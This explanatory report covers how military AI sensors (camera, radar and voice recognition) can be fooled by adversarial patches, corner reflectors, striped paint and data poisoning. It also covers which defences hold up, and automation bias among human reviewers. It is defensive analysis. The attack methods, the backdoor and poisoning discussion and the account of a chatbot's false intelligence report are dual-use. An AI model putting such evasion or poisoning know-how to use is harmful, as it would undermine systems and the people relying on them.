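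The same limits apply to some work on ships. In *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (2020), Løkken, Brattli and colleagues built on their earlier experiments at Norway's defence research establishment, in which they added patterns to images of frigates. They found that a pattern trained against several networks at once could weaken a wider range of networks. Painting such a pattern on a frigate and trying it at sea would be a much harder test.

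An infrared attack on the scene itself would need a pattern of heat. Paint that looks striped in daylight can be nearly the same temperature all over, so a thermal camera may not show the stripes.

### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images differ from photographs in ways that help both attackers and defenders. They are grainy and full of artefacts, and a vehicle may be little more than a cluster of bright points. Zhang and colleagues think a trained analyst could tell apart the ten vehicle types in MSTAR, a public US Air Force collection of SAR images, but a layperson probably could not. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to give the task to software. Neural networks have correctly identified more than 99% of the vehicles in MSTAR images that each show one centred vehicle.

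An attacker can change a SAR image with a corner reflector, a simple metal shape that sends radar pulses back towards their source. Size is much less of a problem than for a printed patch, because a reflector about a foot wide can appear brighter than the objects around it.

Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors in simulation. They trained a detector to find and identify MSTAR vehicles placed in larger radar scenes, and it achieved an mAP of 57. When they added the computed echo of a reflector to the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32. Reflectors in random positions left it at 57. After they retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, the score recovered to 56. They concluded that reflectors are a poor choice for Red, because Blue can train its software to recognise vehicles despite them and because an unexplained bright spot attracts attention.

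The recovery to 56 may not hold if an opponent moves the reflectors, because the researchers retrained and tested the detector with them in the same central position. Blue also has to discover the attack before it can retrain, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that hide objects are hard to discover because they are designed to go unnoticed.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, studied attacks in which the reflectors are carefully positioned. Their program simulates how radar pulses bounce off each reflector and searches for an arrangement that misleads a network from many directions, since the attacker does not know where the radar will be. Four reflectors fooled one classifier 69.1% of the time. The attacker had the network's weights, and the network only had to classify a vehicle, whereas RAND's detector also had to find it, so the two results, both from simulations,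 are not directly comparable. Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody had yet physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a SAR system.

One paper argues that an attack on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) does not need to be subtle, because people find the images hard to read anyway. *SRAW-Attack*, published two months later, treats visibility as a problem for the attacker. SAR images contain little information compared with photographs, so the changes that fool a network often have to be large enough to see. Its method warps the image slightly, mostly in the background, instead of adding a pattern. When the attacker had full knowledge of the target network, the method succeeded 79% of the time on average across eight networks, compared with 70 to 74% for older methods. Its images were also closest to the originals on two of three automatic measures.

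Neither paper tested people. The two positions are compatible if a change can be visible without looking suspicious. An analyst may see an extra bright point and have no reason to suspect tampering, especially in a scene with fences, buildings and other metal objects. A trained analyst who knows the site might notice the change at once. The automatic measures cannot settle this, because similar measures poorly predicted what people noticed in ordinary photographs. *SRAW-Attack* also changes only image files, and acknowledges that producing the same distortion in a real radar image remains challenging.

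Zhang and colleagues note that an opponent with a suitable radio transmitter can put noise or false objects into a SAR image that mislead both software and people, although this requires accurate tracking of the radar. Such an opponent would have no reason to settle for an attack that fools only the AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI adds no practical vulnerability to SAR that radar did not already have. This is plausible for transmitters but less clear for reflectors, because the study did not test whether the reflectors that cut the detector's score from 57 to 32 would also have misled an analyst.

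### Intercepted voices

For signals intelligence, Zhang and colleagues tested speech recordings, partly because public data were available and they wanted to keep the report unclassified. They did not test radar pulses or other electronic emissions. In the scenario, Blue intercepts a message and uses software to recognise the speaker. Red wants to confuse the software but keep the message understandable to its own listeners.

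They compared an adversarial attack, which adds static too faint to hear, with three crude changes. The recordings came from 100 Mandarin speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Lower volume | 75 |
| Adversarial attack | 70 |
| Added static | 56 |
| Lower sampling rate | 32 |

The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second in a digital recording. Lowering it by only 10% did serious damage, and the researchers say that people could not hear the difference. On this evidence, Red would have little reason to mount an adversarial attack.

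The comparison puts the adversarial attack at some disadvantage, because its inventors designed it to corrupt transcriptions, not to disguise speakers. When an attacker uses it as intended and has full knowledge of the model, it can succeed every time. Zhang and colleagues altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward", although they heard no difference.

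Getting the altered speech to Blue's receiver was harder. The team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, which added noise that ruined the attack. The noise also ruined the transcription of unaltered speech, so the test shows more about the weakness of the transcription software than about the attack.

Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about voice systems than about cameras or radar. They cite a newer method, FAKEBOB, which does not need the target's weights and succeeded in 70 to 100% of tests in which a loudspeaker played the sound to a microphone. Those tests took place in quiet rooms with the devices close together, but the researchers thought such attacks could be approaching military relevance. A simple statistical plot clearly separated the crudely altered recordings from normal ones, while the adversarial recordings were much harder to pick out.

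An opponent that encrypts its messages does not need any of these methods. The study excluded encryption because it would leave Blue's software with no speech to analyse.

### What RAND's verdict leaves out

The report's central claim is that physical attacks meant to hide objects are hard to design and deploy, and that cheaper methods often work better. The researchers failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that other teams had reported only their best examples. They thought that simply combining several sensors would make the attacker's task harder still.

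The study left decoys for future work because of limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference. Yet its scenario includes Red flooding Blue with false detections until Blue's analysts either fall behind or stop trusting the system. A decoy can be large, stationary and conspicuous, so some of the obstacles that made the patches on the Jeep fail would not apply.

They also excluded attacks on files and data links. The argument that an intruder would do something more destructive has some force, but an intruder who wants to stay hidden could well prefer altering a video feed to deleting it, because Blue would notice the deletion but might keep trusting an altered feed.

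The RAND report does not discuss data poisoning. A poisoner may not need a distant camera to pick up a delicate pattern, because training can teach the network to respond to something large and simple. The difficulty is then getting the poisoned data into the training set, as the TNO experiments on poisoned detectors showed. RAND's results therefore provide little evidence about how serious poisoning would be for military sensors.

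### Striped trucks and tyres on wings

Armed forces have used paint and scrap material that may be intended to confuse machine vision. Photographs of Russian military trucks with black-and-white stripes appeared in June 2026. *Zebra Trucks*, a report from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, links the stripes to a Ukrainian drone campaign against supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. One of the drones, the US-made Hornet, reportedly lets an operator choose a target that AI may have flagged, then attacks it without further guidance.

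Two specialists told RFE/RL that the stripes could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that patterns missing from a drone's training data would affect its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that striped trucks no longer look like the images the software learned from, although a person can easily tell that they are trucks. He expected any one design to work only briefly, because developers could retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians could then change the paint. A truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared.

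Others are doubtful. Analysts quoted in Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* point out that many drones also carry thermal cameras, which the paint may hardly affect, and that bright stripes make a truck easier for a person to spot. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports in *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* ("Zebra camouflage may fool Ukrainian drones") that Ukrainian experts see almost no point in the stripes. They argue that similar paint on First World War ships was used to confuse optical rangefinders, and that machine vision works on different principles. They are right about the difference, but it does not resolve the argument about unfamiliar training data.

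An earlier case has slightly better support. In 2023, images showed Russian aircraft with car tyres on their wings. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as an example of concealment from AI, saying that with them on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore was in a position to know of relevant tests, but RFE/RL gives no figures, and her remark does not show that any weapon missed an aircraft because of the tyres.

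The photographs prove that someone painted the trucks and laid out the tyres, but experts and officials inferred why. Their inference is reasonable for the stripes, which make no sense as ordinary camouflage. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give details. None of these reports includes a measured drop in detection or a strike that failed because of the paint.

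There is also no sign that anyone computed the stripes or the placing of the tyres against a particular network. If they work, it is because the network was not trained on anything like them, and whoever applies them needs no knowledge of its weights. This fits RAND's finding that crude methods can beat sophisticated ones, as the lower sampling rate did with voices. The difficulty of making adversarial patches therefore gives a force only limited reassurance about its detectors, since an opponent using ordinary paint may find a blind spot by accident.

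## What defences achieve and what they cost

A force can make its networks harder to fool, compare readings from several kinds of sensor, control what goes into its training data, and prepare to repair a model quickly when an attack is discovered. It can also run detectors for tampered data, within the limits already described. Each measure helps against some attacks, but most reduce accuracy or require more computing time or staff.

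### Training on attacked images

The defence with the best record is *adversarial training*, which means training a network on attacked images with their correct labels. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. The version that Mądry and colleagues introduced looks for weights that still give a low loss after the attacker has done the worst possible damage:

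min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the training images. For each batch of images, the program runs a multi-step attack against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

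The truck-and-tank unit shows why this tends to lower accuracy on normal images. Suppose the unit has an extra input, a faint texture that averages +0.02 for tanks and −0.02 for trucks. In ordinary training the slope for its weight starts at −0.01, so the weight rises and the unit uses the texture. If an attacker can shift every input by up to 0.03, then once the weight is positive, the attacker lowers the texture's average for tanks to −0.01. The slope becomes about +0.005, and training pushes the weight back towards zero. The main input only falls from 1.5 to 1.47, so the unit still uses it. The unit is now harder to fool, but it has lost the texture, a non-robust feature that helped it classify normal images.

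Redgrave and Czajka measured this loss. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Only the first column of results is for networks with ordinary training.

| Test images and network | Ordinary training, unaltered | Adversarial training, unaltered | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet18) | 91.67 | 74.39 | 68.33 | 49.59 | 28.40 |
| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | 93.55 | 83.85 | 80.07 | 66.31 | 45.52 |
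| CIFAR-100 (ResNet18) | 70.90 | 53.98 | 47.05 | 29.83 | 14.76 |
| Birds (ResNet50) | 73.72 | 34.63 | 27.79 | 13.37 | 4.59 |
| Birds (DenseNet121) | 76.88 | 37.44 | 30.76 | 15.97 | 5.68 |

The gain is large, since ordinarily trained networks got almost nothing right at 4/255. But the bird classifiers lost more than half of their correct answers on normal photographs. Telling types of armoured vehicle apart is probably more like telling bird species apart than like sorting CIFAR-10's mixture of ships, frogs and aeroplanes. The bird collection also has only about 30 training pictures per species, and military collections are often short of pictures too.

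Milder versions of adversarial training recover much of the lost accuracy. Friendly adversarial training, for example, uses the weakest change that causes an error instead of the most damaging one. It raised the ResNet50 bird classifier's accuracy to 53.19% on normal images and 43.95% at 1/255. Redgrave and Czajka's method leaves the important parts of each training image unaltered. When software chose those parts, accuracy reached 57.21% on normal images but fell to 1.64% at 8/255. When people marked the birds by hand, the method did slightly worse than friendly adversarial training in every test.

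Larger networks and far more data give better results. In the 2020 list of RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened networks, the best CIFAR-10 entry had a robust accuracy of 65.87% at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best entry now has 75.28%, with 93.6% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the best figures are 62.12% at 4/255 and 78.80% on unaltered images. The leading networks use a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and blocks small variations around each internal feature's average that an attacker might otherwise exploit. As of July 2026, the newest network in the ranking dated from 2024.

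Bunzel also compared the ranked networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the hardened networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, at the usual limits. These averages are approximate because about half of the comparisons used a related design, as nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

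More computing power alone seems unlikely to close the gap with human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic pictures, and it classified 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Extrapolating from many smaller training runs, they estimated that matching human performance with 2024 methods would take 25,000 of the fastest chips about 3,000 years. They also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small test, people also got only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because the attack had sometimes changed what these tiny pictures appeared to show. Pictures changed in this way aren't strictly adversarial examples, so some of the shortfall from 100% is a fault of the benchmark.

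The bigger difficulty for a military buyer is that training covers only a particular kind of change. A network hardened against changes of 8 brightness steps has not been trained on a printed panel that completely changes a few hundred pixels, or on stripes on a truck. A developer can add such examples to the training, but only the ones they anticipate.

### Defences that collapsed under better attacks

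Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to test it, and some defences look strong only because they hide the gradient that the attack uses to find damaging perturbations. The attack then fails, although those perturbations still exist. One recent defence combined a network's judgements of an image at several noisy resolutions. When Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% to 11%.

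Another defence cleans each image before the network receives it, for example by compressing and restoring it, which may remove the perturbation. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested several compression programs. With one of them, an attack that used a second network to estimate the missing gradients cut accuracy from 78.7% on normal images to 1%. A standard white-box attack did not reveal this weakness, as accuracy under it was 78.8%. With programs that restored more realistic pictures, accuracy fell only a little under the same kind of test, so cleaning may still have some value.

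A defender can also scramble the input in a way the attacker can't copy. When Zhang and colleagues at RAND shuffled the pixels of every image, attacks became much less effective, but accuracy on ordinary images dropped by 20%, because image networks rely on neighbouring pixels staying together. The RAND team prefers to run detectors on the same scene at several scales, since a patch that works at one scale will probably fail at another. This method seems sound against printed patches, but it multiplies the computing work by the number of scales.

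### Guarantees from random noise

*Certified* defences avoid the problem of untried attacks. As *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) explains, they prove that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. The leading method is *randomized smoothing*. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and reports the most common answer. A small perturbation can't change the count of answers much because the noise is much stronger.

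Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 how large a change the vote can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, then the answer stays the same for any change with an overall length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 2.33 for 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is therefore 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

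Overall length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so changing all 150,528 values by the same amount gives a length 388 times that amount. A radius of 1.16 therefore allows a change of 0.003 per value, about three-quarters of one brightness step. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the same radius allows about five steps. To guarantee 8 steps per value at the larger size with the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 5.2, five times the whole range from black to white, and no network could recognise anything through that much noise.

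The guarantee also rarely applies to patches. Changing just two of the 150,528 values from black to white produces a change of length 1.41, which is outside the radius.

The noise itself lowers accuracy, because at σ = 0.5 it moves a typical pixel value by half the brightness range, and a network has to learn to cope with that. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for several kinds of noise under a different limit, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. With one of the better earlier methods, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images gave correct, guaranteed answers for 69.8% of images at a total change of 0.5, and for 29.2% at 3. Without noise in training, the figure was about 10%, no better than guessing.

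Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a real network, so the software estimates it from a sample. Suppose σ = 0.5, every noisy copy gets the same answer, and the operator wants 99.9% confidence in the certificate. Then 100 copies support a radius of 0.75, 1,000 support 1.23, and 10,000 support 1.60. For video at 30 frames a second, 10,000 copies of each frame means running the network 300,000 times a second. The Laplace-bridged method cuts the work nearly tenfold but is still far too slow for live video on a drone.

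*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a method without random sampling, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high where security depends on the certificate. That seems too strict for aerial surveillance, where the detector's ordinary errors are far more common. Smoothing has the advantage of working with large networks of any design, while most methods that analyse a network's internals work only on small ones, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). But it was designed to classify whole images, and analysts mostly need detectors. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a network that confidently mistakes an unfamiliar striped truck for a building can receive a certificate for "building".

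### Several sensors and a vote

A printed patch that confuses a camera does nothing to a radar, so comparing sensors should make an attacker's work harder. *Sensor fusion*, which combines several sensors' findings into one judgement, is an important part of Zhang and colleagues' argument that the threat is manageable. They note that the attacks they knew of worked on one type of sensor at a time.

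The simplest form of fusion is a majority vote. If an attacker fools each of three sensors 30% of the time, and the failures are independent, the vote is wrong when exactly two sensors fail (3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 18.9%) or all three do (0.3³ = 2.7%), for a total of 21.6%. This is a modest improvement over a single sensor, and it requires two more. If the three always fail together, the vote is wrong 30% of the time and the extra sensors don't help. If each sensor fails 60% of the time, independently, the vote is wrong 64.8% of the time, which is worse than using a single sensor.

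A force that mainly fears missing a vehicle could instead raise an alarm whenever any sensor reports one. If each of the three sensors misses 30% of vehicles, all three would miss the same vehicle only 2.7% of the time. However, the false alarm rate would rise from 1% for each sensor to almost 3% for the group. The rule also helps an opponent who uses decoys, because a decoy has to trigger only one sensor.

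Defences that combine sensors or detectors rely on the weak assumption that these fail independently. Fog, foliage or a tunnel can affect several sensors at once, and detectors trained on shared data can share faults. NSA recommends using an ensemble of models because poisoned data may affect only some of them, but the models can also share faults if all of them were trained on that data.

RAND illustrates a shared failure with a road accident that involved no attacker. On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, the system reclassified her at least six times, using classes such as vehicle, bicycle and "other". It discarded her earlier positions each time and treated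 anything classed as "other" as stationary, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact.

Zhang and colleagues infer from the official investigation that the car relied on whichever sensor had reported most recently, rather than on a majority vote. A majority vote would also have failed, because two of the three sensors did not detect the pedestrian correctly. She was walking a bicycle outside a crossing, which was an unusual case for more than one sensor at the same time.

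RAND recommends software that keeps a running list of the objects in a scene and matches each new detection to it, even if the object's label has changed. After a fatal collision involving one of its self-driving test cars, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision. With such a record, a surveillance system could weigh a radar detection from a minute ago against a camera that now finds nothing. This only helps if several sensors observe the same place at nearly the same time, which is impossible for a small drone with one camera. RAND bases its case for combining sensors on reasoning and the Uber accident. It did not attack a combined system to measure how well it held up.

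### Records and signatures for training data

None of these measures stops poisoned data from entering a training set. The 2025 guidance that NSA wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners treats this as a supply-chain problem and recommends a *provenance* record, a log of where each item came from and what has happened to it since. The log should be append-only, so people can add entries but not change old ones, and anyone who revises an item should sign the change with a personal digital key. If someone permanently crops or resizes a picture, the new version should get its own entry. Before each training run, software should check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the developers should stop and audit the whole collection.

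For collections that are only lists of web addresses, the guidance tells the compiler to publish a hash of each picture, a short code calculated from the file, so that downloaders can discard any picture that has changed. This defeats the $60 attack on expired domains, with little drawback except that downloaders also discard pictures whose owners changed them for innocent reasons. Where no trusted original exists, the guidance suggests accepting a picture and caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them.

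As with signed sensor data, these checks detect only later changes, so a clean-label poisoned image from a trusted contributor would pass them all. The guidance says that subtle edits which look valid to reviewers are harder to defend against, and it calls filtering out malicious data a best-effort task. It also advises buyers to ask suppliers for a formal certificate that their data and models are free of known compromised data. This gives suppliers a reason to look for compromised data, but the certificate doesn't cover poison that nobody has found.

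The guidance's advice to outnumber poisoned items with clean data, so that the model "forgets" them, looks doubtful. More clean data should help against random errors, but it did little to protect the language models that Souly and colleagues studied, and it strengthened some of the backdoors that Clarke and colleagues tested.

A trusted test set is a cheaper safeguard. A separate team gathers the test pictures from other places, signs them and keeps them away from the developers, so that poisoned training data can't distort the scores. Such a set would expose a model that had learned to associate launchers with concrete, but it would reveal a planted trigger only if one of the pictures contained it. The NSA wants developers to repeat their tests whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. For a system that learns from analysts' marks, that could mean every few days.

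Provenance records are probably most useful after something has gone wrong. If analysts trace an error to one contributor, they can use the records to find which other images came from the same source and which models were trained on them. Without the records, developers may have to discard the entire collection.

### Finding an attack and retraining

Zhang and colleagues expect some attacks to succeed and compare this with the contest over radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment. The advantage went to the side that noticed a failure sooner, then withdrew and replaced the equipment. They estimate that developing a software patch or new tactics takes days to weeks, installing an update takes hours, and retraining personnel takes weeks. An adversarial attack therefore works only once if the defender discovers it, and an opponent is unlikely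 to keep repainting a football-field-sized pattern that the defender can learn to recognise within days.

The argument is strongest for decoys, because a false detection goes to an analyst, who can recognise it and add it to the training data. A hidden vehicle, however, produces no detection to review. RAND's researchers give no figure for how long such an attack takes to discover. They say the time varies widely and depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people make spot checks.

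Spot checks can work well for video. Suppose analysts review a random 1% of the frames in which the software found nothing. At 30 frames a second, a patch that hides a tank for ten seconds affects 300 frames, and the chance that at least one of them reaches an analyst is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For a single satellite picture the chance is 1%. If the software dismisses a million frames a day, checking 1% of them at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours of work a day. Detectors also miss vehicles for ordinary reasons, so one missed tank doesn't prove an attack, and someone has to notice that the misses have something in common.

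DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has sponsored work on finding weaknesses before an enemy does. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, supported research on defences and released public tools for testing them, including the Armory platform. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which followed in 2025, aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. There is good reason for such a team, because defences have collapsed in laboratory retests and a developer who tests only against known attacks is likely to overestimate how robust a model is.

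Once a force knows about an attack, it can switch to another model while it retrains the first. Zhang and colleagues tested one way to prepare spares, splitting the training data into three parts and training a separate model on each. Every model was weaker because it had less data to learn from. Under a black-box attack, the three were 10 to 12% accurate, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The researchers suggest keeping spares this way only if the model is likely to be stolen.

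Retraining usually stops the specific attack the defender has found, as it did with RAND's radar reflectors, but the opponent can then vary the attack. Each retrained model also needs new tests before anyone relies on it, partly for legal reasons. Retraining quickly helps less if the opponent needs the attack to work only once, for example to hide the movement of forces in the first hours of a war.

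## What undetected manipulation does to military reliance on AI sensing

No available defence fully removes the weakness, so the harm from an undetected manipulation depends on how far commanders act on their software's output and on who checks it first.

### How armed forces use AI sensing now

The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds and which grew out of Project Maven. CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes it in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* as a program that combines many kinds of intelligence on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources with it in 2024. Image networks search satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. An operator can select a box, compare the aircraft and weapons within reach,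 order a strike and watch the result in the same program. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it has since reached about 80,000, based on the growth rate Palantir claims. Some NATO allies also use it.

The US military first linked computer vision to particular strikes in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, quotes Central Command official Schuyler Moore as saying that the technology had helped to identify where there might be threats.

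The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, involved far more strikes. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have managed before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

These figures show heavy use of Maven but give little indication of how much depended on AI sensing. Many of the targets were command centres, air-defence sites and factories, which staff can list before a war. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes an intelligence staff that builds a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources, along with a list of places not to strike. Weapons specialists, lawyers and planners then work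 from the database, and an image network is one contributor to it. There is also no public measure of the network's accuracy in Iran, since the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance to Al-Monitor (2026).

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* lists Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting AI to support military decisions. It also says Iran reportedly used commercial AI models to find US bases.

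### What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

US policy still requires a person to select every target, according to Defense One. Alhajjar argued in 2022 that people in the loop can recognise an adversarial attack and correct the system's behaviour. This is most plausible for false detections in photographs, where a reviewer who sees a bus labelled "missile launcher" can correct the label. Most reviewers would find errors much harder to recognise in radar images and radio signals.

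Missed objects are a harder problem. Suppose an enemy has 20 vehicles in an area, and the software finds 18 of them and reports two that aren't there. A perfect reviewer deletes the two false reports and passes on 18. If the enemy then hides ten of those 18 from the software, the reviewer passes on only eight, because the screen looks the same as it would if the enemy had fewer vehicles out. RAND's 2022 scenario had this weakness because people saw only positive detections.

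Someone would have to look at the pictures the software had left unmarked to find the missing ten. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Keeping up with Maxar's imagery by hand would take about 31,000 analysts.

A reviewer can reject a false detection but may defer to the software instead. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* defines this tendency, *automation bias*, as over-reliance on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had classified as enemy missiles, killing three airmen. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine US Army and Navy air-defence incidents, among other cases,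 and conclude that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

Radiology is a closer parallel to reading military images. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when software gave them wrong suggestions. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to overlook problems that the automation had not flagged. An image analyst would make the same kind of error, called an error of omission, by missing a vehicle that manipulation had hidden from the software.

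*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on military decisions in which people in nine countries did an identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A little training could therefore leave people worse at using AI advice than no training would, at least for a while.

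A later study compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Horowitz told Defense One in May 2026 that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias in the military, though he thought the cadets' training was probably not typical of the armed forces. The cadets also differed from the public in age, in having been selected for the academy, and in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

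*Black Box Warfare*, the largest military experiment on reliance on AI, tested a close replica of a real AI targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). The researchers found strong evidence of *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, although automation bias is the more widespread fear. The aversion was strongest when a strike risked heavy harm to civilians.

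The Israeli result is a good reason not to assume that soldiers simply obey the software. But participants in an experiment know that nobody will die and that someone is studying their judgment. A reviewer who has approved 99 correct boxes in a row during a busy night is in a different position. At the first-day pace in Iran, a targeting cell of 20 people working 12 hours each would have about 14 minutes of one person's time per target, for every task involved. (US Central Command presumably had far more staff, and much of the checking should have happened before the war. The figure of 20 comes from an Army exercise in which a cell of that size, using Maven, matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 people in 2003.)

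### The school at Minab

Human checks can fail without any deception. On the first day, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to Defense One, the preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, so the building stayed in the target data.

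This is an ordinary form of accidental data pollution, an outdated label. It is unclear whether AI had any part in choosing the target. US officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and the sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) agreed. Defense One argues instead that Maven let the military pick targets faster than people could verify them. That is an inference from the outcome, and an old record can also survive slow checking. This one had survived for a decade.

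Jack Shanahan, the retired general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added, according to The Decoder, that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, formally requiring a human reviewer may make little practical difference. Nilza Amaral of the London institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

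The case is instructive for a manipulator because a false or outdated entry in a trusted database passed through several stages of a process, each involving people, without anyone having to attack the network.

### When every copy fails together

Human analysts make different mistakes, so one may miss a truck under trees while another finds a similar truck elsewhere. Because copies of a network have the same weights, a pattern that hides a truck from one copy will hide it from all of them under the same conditions.

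Average accuracy does not show whether errors are independent or shared. If 100 analysts each watch one disguised truck, and each independently has a 10% chance of missing it, they will miss about ten trucks, and the chance of missing more than 20 is roughly one in a thousand. If 100 copies of one network watch the trucks instead, and the disguise has a 10% chance of defeating that network, the average is still ten missed trucks, but the likely results are zero (90% of the time) and 100 (10% of the time). A commander can plan around losing sight of ten trucks, but losing sight of a whole column is much worse, and it would happen just when the enemy had chosen to move.

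Attackers also gain more from the same effort when many systems run copies of one model. Recovering the model from one captured drone exposes every other drone that runs it, and an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a widely used pretrained network only once. Allies who use the same software may have the same fault.

Real conditions would be less extreme than either case. The copies see the trucks from different heights and angles, so a disguise may fail for some of them. Human errors are not independent either, because analysts share training manuals, doctrine and databases. Everyone who consulted the entry for the Minab building would have got the same wrong answer. One clear advantage of a common model is that a single correction can go out to every copy.

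Buying image networks from several suppliers could reduce the military's exposure to a flaw in any one of them, but the networks may still fail together if their makers trained them on the same pictures. The Pentagon has recently promised something similar for language models. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted in remarks quoted by CSIS that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for the language models in its classified systems. He was referring to its dependence on Anthropic, with which it had fallen out over terms of use, and to how long it takes to connect a replacement. Adding language models from other suppliers would not fix a flaw in the image networks, which another agency produced.

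### The Chinese ship

The best-known recent case of AI misleading a military command involved a false intelligence report, not an image network. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes how the report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

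Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

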